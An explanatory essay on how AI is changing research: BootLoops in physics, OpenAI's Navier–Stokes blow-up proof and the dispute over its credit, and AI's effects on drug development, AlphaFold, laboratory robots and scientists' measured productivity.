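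BootLoops began with Feynman integrals, the sums that physicists must evaluate to get an amplitude. It finds an exact formula without doing the integration directly (Schwartz 2026, *BootLoops*). The programs first work out where the integral can be singular, for example where it becomes infinite, which limits the functions the answer can contain. They then calculate the integral very precisely at a few points and look for simple exact coefficients that fit, much as a person might recognise 4.934802 as π²/2. Finally, they test the formula at points not used to find it, where it must agree with an independent calculation to at least 30 digits.

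Schwartz reports 30 integrals that passed this test. Fifteen of the answers matched published results, and he found no earlier calculation of the other fifteen. The test is not a proof, but two unrelated numbers would agree to 30 digits by chance only about once in 10^30 tries. For this kind of theoretical physics, checking an answer is almost as easy and conclusive as in mathematics.

The toolkit also performs three kinds of calculation that are useful outside physics. For some problems, it can list every possible case and prove that none is missing. It can repeat a calculation with strict limits on the rounding error. It can also compute "Bayesian evidence", the probability of the observed data under a hypothesis. Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in ten throws. A fair coin would produce the exact sequence of heads and tails observed with probability 1 in 1,024. If the coin could have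 any bias, with all biases equally likely beforehand, the probability is 1 in 495. The data therefore favour a biased coin by a factor of about 2.1.

Biologists make the same comparison when they use DNA to decide between possible family trees of species. The sums are much larger, and for thirty years researchers have estimated them by random sampling. For some models, these sums have the same mathematical form as Feynman integrals, so programs written for particle physics can compute them exactly.

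Claude found a similar link to ecology. Stephen Hubbell's neutral theory proposes that chance births, deaths and migration could explain the mix of tree species in a forest. Rampal Etienne published an equation for testing this in 2005, but it took too much computation to use on large forests. Zinner (2026), in *The Grind Makes the Scientist*, reports that Schwartz applied the new tools to tree counts from Barro Colorado Island in Panama and found that the mix of species was changing 4.5 times faster than neutral theory allows. If that holds up, chance alone cannot explain the mix of species in that forest.

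The links were often "technically correct but scientifically unremarkable at first", according to the summary of Schwartz's essay. This is probably because Claude was matching mathematical forms, and two problems can share a form even if nobody in the second field needs a more exact answer. In the coin example, a factor below about three counts as weak evidence, even if it is computed to a hundred digits. Ecologists also had other ways to test neutral theory. Schwartz therefore worked with specialists, who could direct the toolkit to questions that mattered in their fields. For example, exact arithmetic matters when a rounding error could put a reading on the wrong side of a legal limit, and one proposed use of BootLoops is checking calculations under the American ozone standard.

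His work in economics shows the same need for judgement on a larger scale. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language model on the published data and code of 4,452 economics articles. Anthropic paid Schwartz for this project. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, made a calculation more than ten times faster in 496, and produced a new extension of the analysis in 923. An economist would still have to decide which discrepancies affect a conclusion and which extensions are worth reading.

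### What OpenAI proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids. They treat a fluid as continuous, although real fluids consist of molecules. Engineers use the equations to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, or "blow-up", in which its speed becomes infinite somewhere within a finite time.

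OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, gave a proof that a fluid's speed can grow to infinity in a finite time, known as blow-up, and the Lean checker accepted a version of the proof. The fluid has constant density and starts at rest. OpenAI's system constructed an outside force that causes blow-up while the fluid's total energy stays finite. The force is smooth, meaning that it has no jumps or sharp corners.

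This proves statement C in the Clay Institute's official description of the problem, and statement D, a version in which space repeats like a tiled pattern. Either one is enough to resolve the prize problem. The proof leaves open statements A and B, which say that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. OpenAI's example needs the force because a fluid at rest stays at rest if nothing pushes it. Howlett reports in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that most experts leave the force out of the equations because they had assumed that it made no difference to blow-up.

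The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand. Fluid in a shrinking region can speed up without limit while its total energy stays finite. If the region shrinks to a tenth of its size in every direction, it contains a thousandth as much fluid. Even if that fluid moves ten times as fast, which gives each kilogram 100 times the energy, the region's total energy falls to a tenth. The hard part was keeping the outside force smooth. The terms in the equations grow enormous as the vortex tightens, and they have to cancel almost exactly to keep the force from becoming infinite too.

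OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of AI agents. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler proof and passed the most useful ideas between groups. The group that found the proof, 88 hours after the effort began, had about 10,000 agents. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes an OpenAI researcher's estimate that the computing cost several million dollars.

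### The dispute over credit

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced related results with the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge. Using several companies' models, including OpenAI's, they proved blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. Both teams relied on a strategy that the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. It combines an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one that blows up, but their version needed a force that was not smooth. AI helped make the strategy work with a smooth force.

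The dispute is about how OpenAI came to work on the problem. OpenAI says it began on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and later connected the rumours to Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster objected that OpenAI had started only after information about the pair's work reached it. According to Quanta Magazine, he also appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from work the pair had done using OpenAI's models. OpenAI denied this, saying that nobody there had seen the pair's work before publication and that it had accessed no user data to solve the problem. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It also acknowledged that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with a force.

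The Lean check settles whether the theorem is true, but the dispute over credit affects what the proof shows about AI. A rumour that someone has solved a problem is a strong hint that it is within reach. The intensive guidance by OpenAI's staff also makes the result a weaker example of unaided discovery than one might infer from the 88 hours.

### From the theorem to turbulence and aircraft

A theorem about the equations would not by itself help predict turbulence, the irregular swirling of fast-moving fluids. Quanta Magazine points out that the proof has no immediate practical consequences, because the equations stop describing a real fluid at the scale of molecules.

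Turbulence is hard to predict mostly because computers are not powerful enough. The air around an airliner contains swirls ranging from metres across to less than a millimetre, and no computer can follow them all. By a standard estimate, the computing needed rises roughly with the cube of the Reynolds number, which measures a flow's momentum relative to its viscosity. A tenfold increase in that number therefore takes about 1,000 times as much computing. Engineers instead replace the small swirls with approximate formulas tuned to measurements. OpenAI's proof does not give them a faster calculation or a better formula. The techniques behind it might eventually lead to one, but nobody has shown that yet.

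AI could improve turbulence prediction without using the theorem. Musser's *When AI Can Do It All, What Will Be Left* describes "surrogate" models, neural networks that learn from full simulations and then imitate their output much faster. Physicists, climate scientists and others already use them. A surrogate model of turbulence would be shown to work if its predictions matched measured flows that were not in its training data.

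Accurate airflow predictions would be only one step towards a better aircraft. Engineers would still have to use them to find a shape with less drag, confirm it in a wind tunnel, and make it strong, light and affordable to build. Test pilots would have to fly it, and regulators would have to certify it. If predicting airflow took up a tenth of the development work, instant predictions would speed up the whole project by only about 11%. The benefit would be larger if engineers found a shape they would otherwise have missed, and it could be measured by the fuel saved in service.

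### Can AI "solve physics"?

The astrophysicist Adam Frank thinks that results like these have limited implications for other sciences. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, Frank (2026) compares mathematics to chess, since both follow formal rules and so were always going to suit machines that apply rules step by step. People also gave the machines the problems and the record of earlier attempts. But physics begins with experiments, and AI cannot anticipate what a new experiment will find. Nor could anyone derive mountains, planets or societies from axioms. Someone has to live among these things to know that they exist and what about them needs explaining, and Frank thinks that today's AI is very bad at this kind of understanding.

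The comparison with chess explains less than Frank suggests. For decades, computers could beat people at chess but could not prove famous conjectures, even though mathematics had formal rules the whole time. Those rules make proofs easy to check, but something else had to change before computers could find them.

A better reply to Frank is that much of physics does consist of stated problems. Physicists already know the laws that govern fluids, atoms and most materials, but often they cannot calculate what those laws imply. Experimenters had already measured the C-parameter, for example, but physicists lacked a reliable prediction of it. Schwartz's paper supplied one, and physicists began a follow-up project to compare it with the existing data, which did not require a new collider.

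Even Einstein depended on years of other people's experiments, as Frank says, but those experiments were finished by the time he used them. Burtsev and colleagues trace special relativity to a contradiction Einstein noticed between classical mechanics and the theory of electromagnetism. A machine that could spot such contradictions in existing results might make large advances without a laboratory, though no AI system had done so when they wrote in June. The links that models have drawn between fields are unremarkable, which also supports Frank's point about context, but this weakness of current systems may not last.

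The disagreement comes down to whether a given problem lacks a calculation or a measurement. AI could do a lot for the physics of fluids and materials, where the laws are known. It could do less to identify dark matter, the unseen substance whose gravity holds galaxies together, because existing observations fit many explanations. Schwartz, who is much more enthusiastic about AI than Frank, agrees that theory cannot replace measurement. He advises students to consider experimental work, which can involve manual tasks such as tightening a flange by feel inside a vacuum chamber.

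### More models than experiments can test

Large experiments are slow and expensive. The particle physicist Kyle Cranmer said on a panel described by Musser that they take 10 to 20 years to plan and carry out. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and recorded its first collisions in 2009. The machine cost more than four billion Swiss francs. LIGO, an American observatory, began construction in 1994, made the first detection of gravitational waves in 2015 and cost about $1 billion. The James Webb Space Telescope took more than two decades and cost about $10 billion. By comparison, OpenAI's most famous proof took less than a week and cost a few million dollars.

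AI could widen the gap between the number of theories physicists propose and the number they can test. Suppose theorists produce ten testable models a year and experimenters can test five, so the backlog grows by five a year. If AI raises the theorists' output to 100 and experimenters still test five, the backlog grows by 95 a year. Theorists would be far more productive as measured by models proposed, but physicists would learn about nature no faster.

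One experiment can often test many models. A single set of collider data can rule out hundreds, and a model can be tested without a new machine if it predicts something experimenters have already recorded. AI can also help theorists pick out models whose predictions differ enough for an experiment to tell them apart. Reusing data and choosing models this way could greatly reduce the need for new experiments, but only if the right data exist.

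Missing data can limit how much AI speeds up physics. The Large Hadron Collider's detectors discard 99.98% of the data they collect. Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, a physicist at ETH Zurich, said that saving more would require extra cables and circuitry, which would get in the way of the particles. Physicists use AI to help decide what to keep, and better choices could let them learn more from the same machine. But if a new theory predicts a signal that the detectors discarded, physicists have to collect new data.

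Some theories can only be tested with a new machine. The Future Circular Collider, CERN's proposed successor to the Large Hadron Collider, would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs and would not start operating until the mid-2040s. If an AI system proposed a theory today that only that collider could test, physicists would wait about twenty years to find out whether it was right.

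## Biology, chemistry and medicine

Biologists and chemists mostly use cheaper equipment than particle physicists, but they have to wait for cells to grow, reactions to finish and patients to recover or get worse. Developing a drug involves all of these waits. Companies and regulators have recorded how long each step takes, what it costs and how often it fails, so researchers can estimate how much AI could speed up drug development.

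### From an idea to an approved drug

Most drugs are small molecules that bind to a protein and change what it does. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) uses the HIV drug saquinavir as an example. HIV needs an enzyme called HIV-1 protease to copy itself, and experimenters had found that viruses with a disabled protease were not infectious. Biologists published the enzyme's three-dimensional shape in 1989, and chemists designed molecules to fit into the enzyme and block it. After animal studies and trials in people, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved saquinavir in 1995.

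Most drugs take much longer, and most candidates fail. Phase 1 trials test safety and dose in a few dozen people. Phase 2 trials test a few hundred patients for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 trials test it in many more. The table gives typical figures for one candidate, with costs in 2018 dollars.

| Stage | Time | Chance of passing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery: finding a target and a molecule | 4.5 years | 51% | Included in the next row |
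| Laboratory and animal testing | 1 year | 68% | $12 million |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 60% | $7 million |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 36% | $21 million |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 66% | $89 million |
| FDA review | 1.3 years | 88% | $3 million |
| Total | 16 years | 4% | $132 million |

The costs and most of the chances of success come from a model built for the US government and described in *Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024). The chance of success in discovery combines three steps listed in *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020), a review of earlier studies. The first two times come from *Business Risk Mitigation in the Development Process*, and the other times come from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. These sources cover different sets of drugs, so the 16-year total is approximate.

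The $132 million excludes the cost of failed drugs. A company has to put about eight candidates into Phase 1 for each one that reaches the market, and with the failures included, the same figures give about $454 million per approved drug. Sertkaya and Berger also count the return investors could have earned elsewhere, at 11% a year, which raises the cost to $845 million. Other published estimates run from about $300 million to more than $4 billion, depending on the disease and the method.

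### If AI made all the thinking instant

Suppose AI did all the reading, planning, design and analysis instantly, while experiments and trials took as long as they do now. Nobody has measured how much of the 16 years this would remove. A reasonable guess is half of the discovery time, plus the half a year spent writing plans and analysing results in each of the three trial phases. That would cut the total by 3.75 years to 12.25, a speed-up of 1.3 times. If discovery needed no laboratory work, the saving would rise to six years and the speed-up to 1.6 times. A drug idea from December 2026 would then reach patients in late 2036 at the earliest.

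Finishing 3.75 years sooner would also cut the effective cost of a dollar spent at the outset by about a third, assuming an 11% annual cost of capital.

So far, trials have not become shorter. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) gives the typical length of clinical development as 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that the gaps between trials had grown by three months. AI could help shorten those gaps, which companies use partly to analyse one trial and plan the next. It would help less with patient recruitment, which also slowed development in 2025.

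### If AI also chose better candidates

AI could help far more by predicting which drugs will fail. With better predictions, a successful drug would take just as long to develop, but companies would waste less on the ones that fail. The next table applies the same model to several cases.

| Change | Approvals per 100 candidates entering Phase 1 | Spending per approved drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | $454 million |
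| Phase 1 success rises from 60% to 75% | 16 | $415 million |
| Phase 2 success doubles to 72% | 25 | $306 million |
| Both | 31 | $286 million |
| No candidate ever fails | 100 | $132 million |

Doubling the Phase 2 success rate doubles the number of approvals but cuts spending per approval by only a third, because each approval still takes the same amount of expensive Phase 3 testing. Patients with an untreatable disease could gain more than these figures show, because developers have often spent a decade or more on a candidate by the time it fails in Phase 2, and a field with only a few ideas may then have to start again.

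The 75% in the table is the share of AI-enabled drugs at small companies that passed Phase 1 over the latest three years, according to *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026). That is well above the rate for comparable drugs developed without AI. The AI-enabled drugs did no better than the others in Phase 2, and too few had reached Phase 3 to compare.

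This fits what the two phases test. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, which depends heavily on the molecule. Later failures have more to do with the target. In one analysis of Phase 2 and 3 failures, 56% of the drugs failed because they did not work well enough and 28% because they were unsafe. Most of the programmes Roland studied used AI to design a molecule for a target that biologists already knew. AI therefore seems to produce better molecules, but there is still no evidence that it chooses better targets. The sample is small, however, and companies that work on familiar targets may do better in Phase 1 with or without AI.

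Individual drugs have had mixed results. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) notes that Verge Genomics' treatment for the nerve disease ALS, whose target AI had identified, did not get past an early trial. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) found no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval as of October 2026. The closest was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, but people dispute whether it counts as AI-discovered because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

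The history of drug research gives a reason for caution. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) quotes a review which found that chemists could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year after the 1980s and 1990s, that DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster, and that testing a library of compounds against a protein cost a tenth as much. Yet *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reports that the number of new drugs per research dollar, after inflation, fell about 80-fold over six decades. Part of the fall is probably because companies found the easier drugs first and regulators now ask for more evidence, but a large increase in the number of candidates did not make up for it. If AI mainly supplies more candidates, the same thing could happen again.

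### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is the best-studied case of AI removing a bottleneck in biology. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the way the chain folds determines what the protein does. Finding the shape of one protein by experiment takes months or years and costs about $100,000 or more. The order of the amino acids is cheap to read from DNA, so biologists had tried for half a century before AlphaFold to predict the shape from the order.

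Researchers tested their programs for predicting protein shapes in a contest that began in 1994. Every two years, the organisers collected predictions for proteins whose shapes experimenters had found but not yet published. A score of 90 out of 100 counted as matching the accuracy of experiments. Through 2016, the winners rarely averaged above 40. AlphaFold averaged almost 60 in 2018, and its successor, AlphaFold 2, averaged almost 90 in 2020. Google DeepMind published 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021 and had raised the total to more than 200 million a year later.

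Determining 200 million protein structures by experiment, at $100,000 each, would cost $20 trillion. That figure overstates the money saved, because nobody would have paid for most of those structures. But a good first estimate of the structure of a protein that no one has studied is now cheap.

AlphaFold depended on data that biologists had spent decades collecting. They founded the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, in 1971, and since the 1990s researchers have had to deposit a structure there before they can publish a paper on it. Redetermining the roughly 130,000 different structures now public would cost at least $13 billion, at $100,000 each. AlphaFold also compares the sequences of related proteins from many organisms to find statistical patterns that show which parts of the chain lie close together. Cheap DNA sequencing had supplied hundreds of millions of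 these sequences.

In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026), Pushmeet Kohli, who runs Google DeepMind's science programme, lists three things that made the problem suitable: a huge number of possible answers, a clear measure of success and plenty of training data. Few other problems in biology have all three. No comparable public archive records what each of hundreds of thousands of molecules did in a human body.

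### What AlphaFold changed

Hill and Stein looked at every structure deposited in the Protein Data Bank from 2017 to early 2024 and found almost no change in the rate of deposits, which suggests that AlphaFold has not replaced experiments. Experimenters used its predictions as a starting point for interpreting their own measurements, and they did not move towards the proteins that it predicts badly. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that by the end of the period more than half of the structures with no close relative among known proteins had started from an AlphaFold prediction.

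Hill and Stein then estimated AlphaFold's effect on the rest of protein science. Only 8% of the 570,000 well-documented proteins they studied had a known structure before AlphaFold. The predictions added little for those proteins but gave new information about the others, so Hill and Stein compared the two groups before and after July 2021. Research on the proteins without a known structure rose by 16% to 25% relative to those with one, and by more than 35% by 2024.

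The biochemist Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's structure for a little-known protein, Tmem81, led the team to suspect that Tmem81 joins two other sperm proteins to form the part that Bouncer recognises. The team still had to run laboratory experiments, which confirmed the idea.

AlphaFold has not led to more early drug research so far. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to a given protein, one of the first steps in finding a drug, and found no increase for the proteins whose structures AlphaFold had revealed. They argue that biologists must find out what a protein does in a disease before anyone has a reason to design a drug for it. However, the estimate is noisy and covers only about three years. Drug companies also keep much of this work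 private, so the data may leave out proteins they have tested.

*AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) reports a more favourable result from comparing researchers. Those who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than a baseline group in structural biology, but published only 2.5% more papers. Papers linked to AlphaFold were twice as likely as the baseline to be cited in a clinical article. Innovation Growth Lab carried out the study with support from Google DeepMind but kept control of the methods.

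The two studies seem to conflict on whether AlphaFold increased experimental work. If a quarter of structural biologists used AlphaFold and it made each of them submit 45% more structures, the field's total would rise by about 11%, but Hill and Stein saw hardly any change. Part of the gap between users and non-users probably comes from who chose to use it. Hill and Stein cite research showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records, but matching cannot remove every such difference. The field-wide figure is therefore the better guide to how much experimental work AlphaFold added.

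In materials science, Google DeepMind's GNoME, trained on decades of public data, proposed 2.2 million new crystal structures and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable. Kohli equates this to 800 years of progress. But a chemist still has to make and measure each material to learn whether it is useful. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) notes that checking an AI model's output in the physical sciences means running the experiment. Unless laboratories speed up too, better predictions will mostly add to the backlog of untested hypotheses.

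### Hands and robots

AI can speed up laboratory work by guiding people or by controlling robots. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the first approach. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks to complete a set of tasks without instructions or a teacher. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. About half of them could use the internet but not language models, while the rest could use both, including the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

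Four of the 77 people with AI completed all the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, and with only nine successes in total, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. On cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without it, a borderline result that could still be due to chance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

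The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the DNA task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos show the physical technique. The trial is weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have those manual skills and could spot a wrong reagent. Models have also improved greatly since mid-2025, so current ones might do better, especially at choosing sequences.

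Robots avoid the problem of teaching people manual skills, and they can work at night. A machine that runs all 168 hours of the week can do 4.2 times as many experiments as one that runs for 40 hours at the same speed. In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, Sisson (2026) reports that automated laboratories now run around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. As the title suggests, they still need people when something breaks.

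Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, has built a laboratory in which robots replace the usual benches. Riddle (2026), in *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*, describes the goal as handing over scientists' most laborious and time-consuming tasks. In February 2026, Ginkgo and OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had designed mixtures for making a protein without living cells, and that robots in this kind of laboratory had tested more than 36,000 of them over six rounds. The best mixture cut the cost of making the protein by 40%. The task suited robots because each test used a tiny amount of liquid and gave a clear reading, which is true of few experiments on animals or patients.

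Checking can go wrong even when robots do the experiments. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an automated laboratory for making solid materials, reported in 2023 that it had produced 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and argued that none of the 41 was a new material, partly because the software had misread the data. At the A-Lab's pace, one laboratory would need about 300 years to attempt all of GNoME's 380,000 stable candidates. Three hundred such laboratories could do it in a year, so more funding could speed up this work if the results could be read correctly.

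### Amodei's forecast for biology

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed asking about the marginal returns to intelligence. He predicted that powerful AI would let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up, though he also discussed bottlenecks at length. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2025) contrasts him with the economist Daron Acemoglu, who left science out of a forecast of AI's economic effects because he thought large AI-driven advances in science were unlikely within ten years. Progress in mathematics in 2026 has since shown that such advances can come quickly in at least one field.

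Agrawal, McHale and Oettl take a middle position. In their model, a team's output depends on its productivity at asking questions, generating ideas, designing tests and carrying them out, and these productivities are multiplied together. A tenfold gain would need AI to make each of the four stages only about 1.8 times as productive. In the strictest version of Jones's model, where one task cannot make up for another, every stage would have to become ten times as productive.

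The drug figures suggest that the multiplicative model suits improvements in the quality of drug candidates, since doubling the chance of success in Phase 2 doubles the number of approved drugs. Jones's model seems better for increases in the number of candidates, because twice as many are of no use without more trials to test them in. Under Jones's formula, physical work limits the gain in biology to about 6.25-fold even if AI is free. Amodei's forecast therefore requires AI, or something else, to change the physical part of research as well.

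A laboratory with enough robots can test a thousand molecules at once, though experiments that build on one another still have to run in sequence. Companies could in principle run ten times as many clinical trials at once, but they would have to find the participants. By Sertkaya and Berger's averages, each approved drug takes about 5,300 trial participants, including those in failed trials. Companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025. Launching ten times as many would take about 4.2 million participants a year instead of 420,000, and companies already struggle to recruit. If AI could prevent every failure, each drug would need about 2,100 participants, so the same number of people would allow 2.5 times as many drugs. A tenfold increase would still require more volunteers or smaller trials.

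**Simulation in place of experiment.** AlphaFold is the strongest evidence that simulation can replace experiment, since it predicts many protein structures about as well as an experiment finds them. But three years after its release, biologists were still running as many structure experiments as before, and research on proteins whose structures had newly become available had grown by about a third, which is evidence against expecting a quick tenfold gain. A simulation that predicted how a drug affects a whole patient would be far more valuable, because it could prevent Phase 2 failures. Training one would probably require measurements from a great many patients, which come from the slow studies that the simulation is supposed to replace.

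**Regulation.** The FDA's review takes about 1.3 of the 16 years, so an instant decision would save only 8% of the time. Regulators affect the timeline more through the trials they require. Experts whom Sertkaya and Berger consulted estimated that a more efficient FDA review process and better contact with companies would cut the expected cost of a drug by 27%, more than any other change they considered. Saquinavir took six years because the FDA created faster routes during the AIDS epidemic, and in 2020 Covid-19 vaccines went from genetic sequence to authorisation in under a year. Both cases show that much of the usual delay is a choice. But the vaccine trials also finished quickly because the virus was spreading fast, so a difference between the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups soon appeared. Even with more capable AI, governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept for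 speed.

A trial of a drug for a slow disease has to last until untreated patients get noticeably worse. Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign instead, such as a substance in the blood, but Sertkaya and Berger's experts expected this to raise the chance of passing Phase 2 by only 2%. Better drugs would help more, because a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients. A Phase 3 trial could shrink from 630 people to about 160. But smaller trials are more likely to miss rare harms. A side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000 has an 85% chance of not appearing among 160 people who take the drug, compared with 18% among 1,700. Regulators could approve a drug after a small trial and keep monitoring patients afterwards, which would get it to people sooner but expose the first patients to more of the risk.

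## What has been measured about researchers' productivity

AI could make scientists more productive by helping them save time, write more papers or make more discoveries. Most studies so far measure time or papers, because discoveries are hard to count. The two largest studies of time saved come from Google and OpenAI, which sell the AI tools the scientists used.

### Time saved: the Google study

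Codreanu and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or Google DeepMind, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a detailed account in Chinese, reports that about three quarters of them said AI saved them time, on average 6.9 hours a week. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) adds that this average covers only the people who reported a saving. If the other quarter saved nothing, the average for the whole sample was about 5.2 hours, and it was lower if AI slowed some of them down.

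The scientists spent part of the time they saved checking what AI produced. Mihai Codreanu, a Google economist and one of the study's leaders, told Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves 6.9 hours, a quarter is about 1.7 hours. Campus Technology calls the 6.9 hours a net saving, so the scientists may already have subtracted the checking time, but people answering a survey don't always do that.

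Codreanu told Gamble that the size of this "verification tax" was one of the findings that surprised him most. Scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share of their saved time on checking. Codreanu expects better models to reduce the time spent checking but not eliminate it, at least in the short and medium term.

Most of the saved time went back into research. According to DeepTech深科技, the scientists used nearly 30% of it to produce more, about 20% to run experiments and collect data, and about another 20% to take on more difficult projects. More than 80% said their own or their laboratory's output had risen over the past three years.

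Google recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Nearly half of the sample used AI every day. Even estimates of how many scientists use AI vary a good deal. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* cites a survey by the publisher Wiley in which 84% of more than 2,400 researchers were active users, while Aiken (2026) cites a 2025 survey that found 58%, up from 37% a year earlier. The surveys' dates and wording explain some of the difference, but who chose to answer probably matters too.

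The study's other main source avoids that problem, though it can't show whether AI helped. Codreanu and colleagues took about 15 million anonymised interactions with Gemini and used automated filters to remove private and educational use, keep the occupations in which research is concentrated, and then pick out the scientific work. This left about 360,000 conversations, about 42% of which involved data analysis and modelling. People in research-heavy occupations used Gemini about 1.8 times as much as their share of employment would predict.

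### The backlog of untested ideas

About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection, and 41% said they had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. When asked what held them back most, 24% of all respondents and 30% of those in the physical sciences and engineering named physical experiments and data collection. These answers fit Jones's model of bottlenecks.

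A longer backlog can mean that scientists have more good ideas than they can test, or that AI has made it easy to produce ideas that are not worth testing. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses. He suspects many are worth considering, because scientists thought them plausible enough to put in the queue. A backlog can also grow when a laboratory loses staff or money, and the survey answers cannot be used to tell these causes apart.

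### Time saved: the OpenAI study

The OpenAI study covers scientists who had applied for expanded access to ChatGPT, so they were probably keener on AI than their peers. Liao and colleagues, all employed or paid by OpenAI, analysed messages from 1,819 of them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports 580,186 messages in total, sent between 20 August and 22 September 2026. A program sorted the messages by type of task, and the researchers saw only the results. This protected the scientists' privacy but meant nobody could check the sorting by hand.

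Reading made up 27.7% of the average scientist's ChatGPT messages and writing 26.9%, while requests for it to carry out a whole research project on its own made up only 0.4%. Of the scientists, 68% had used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, meaning they had sent at least three messages of that kind. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) reports that scientists supplied a specific question in 35% of those messages, asked ChatGPT to improve an existing idea in 36%, and asked it to propose a question in 23%, so they supplied the starting point about three times as often as they asked for one.

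Liao and colleagues also measured how often scientists went back to correct or question an answer. They counted a follow-up when the next scientific message in the same conversation, within seven days, asked for clarification, checking or a revision. Scientists followed up after 31.8% of requests on average, with higher rates for writing (38%) and code (34%).

The follow-up rate is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT was wrong. A scientist may ask for a second draft because the first gave them a better idea, or may give up on a bad answer without replying, or not notice the mistake. The scientists' complaints are easier to interpret. In a separate survey about the programme, 45.4% listed the time spent checking and correcting output as a difficulty, the most common complaint.

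For the productivity estimate, OpenAI surveyed 251 of the scientists. They estimated that the same work, done to the same standard, would take 1.9 times as long without AI, averaged over eight research activities. The figure was highest for writing software, at 2.83, and lowest for managing research, at 1.35.

OpenAI's figure covers only research activities, while Google's 6.9 hours covers a whole working week, so the two are not directly comparable, though OpenAI's looks far larger. Someone who works 40 hours and saves 6.9 would need 46.9 hours to do the same work without AI, or 1.17 times as long. In SciNet, the catalogue of scientific work behind Anthropic's estimates, research takes up 36.6% of researchers' working hours, or about 14.6 hours of a 40-hour week. If all 6.9 saved hours came out of research, the same research would take 21.5 hours without AI, or about 1.5 times as long.

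| Estimate | How many times as long the same work would take without AI |
|---|---|
| Google, whole 40-hour week | 1.17 |
| Google, if all the saving came from 14.6 hours of research | 1.5 |
| OpenAI, managing research | 1.35 |
| OpenAI, average of eight research activities | 1.9 |
| OpenAI, writing software | 2.83 |

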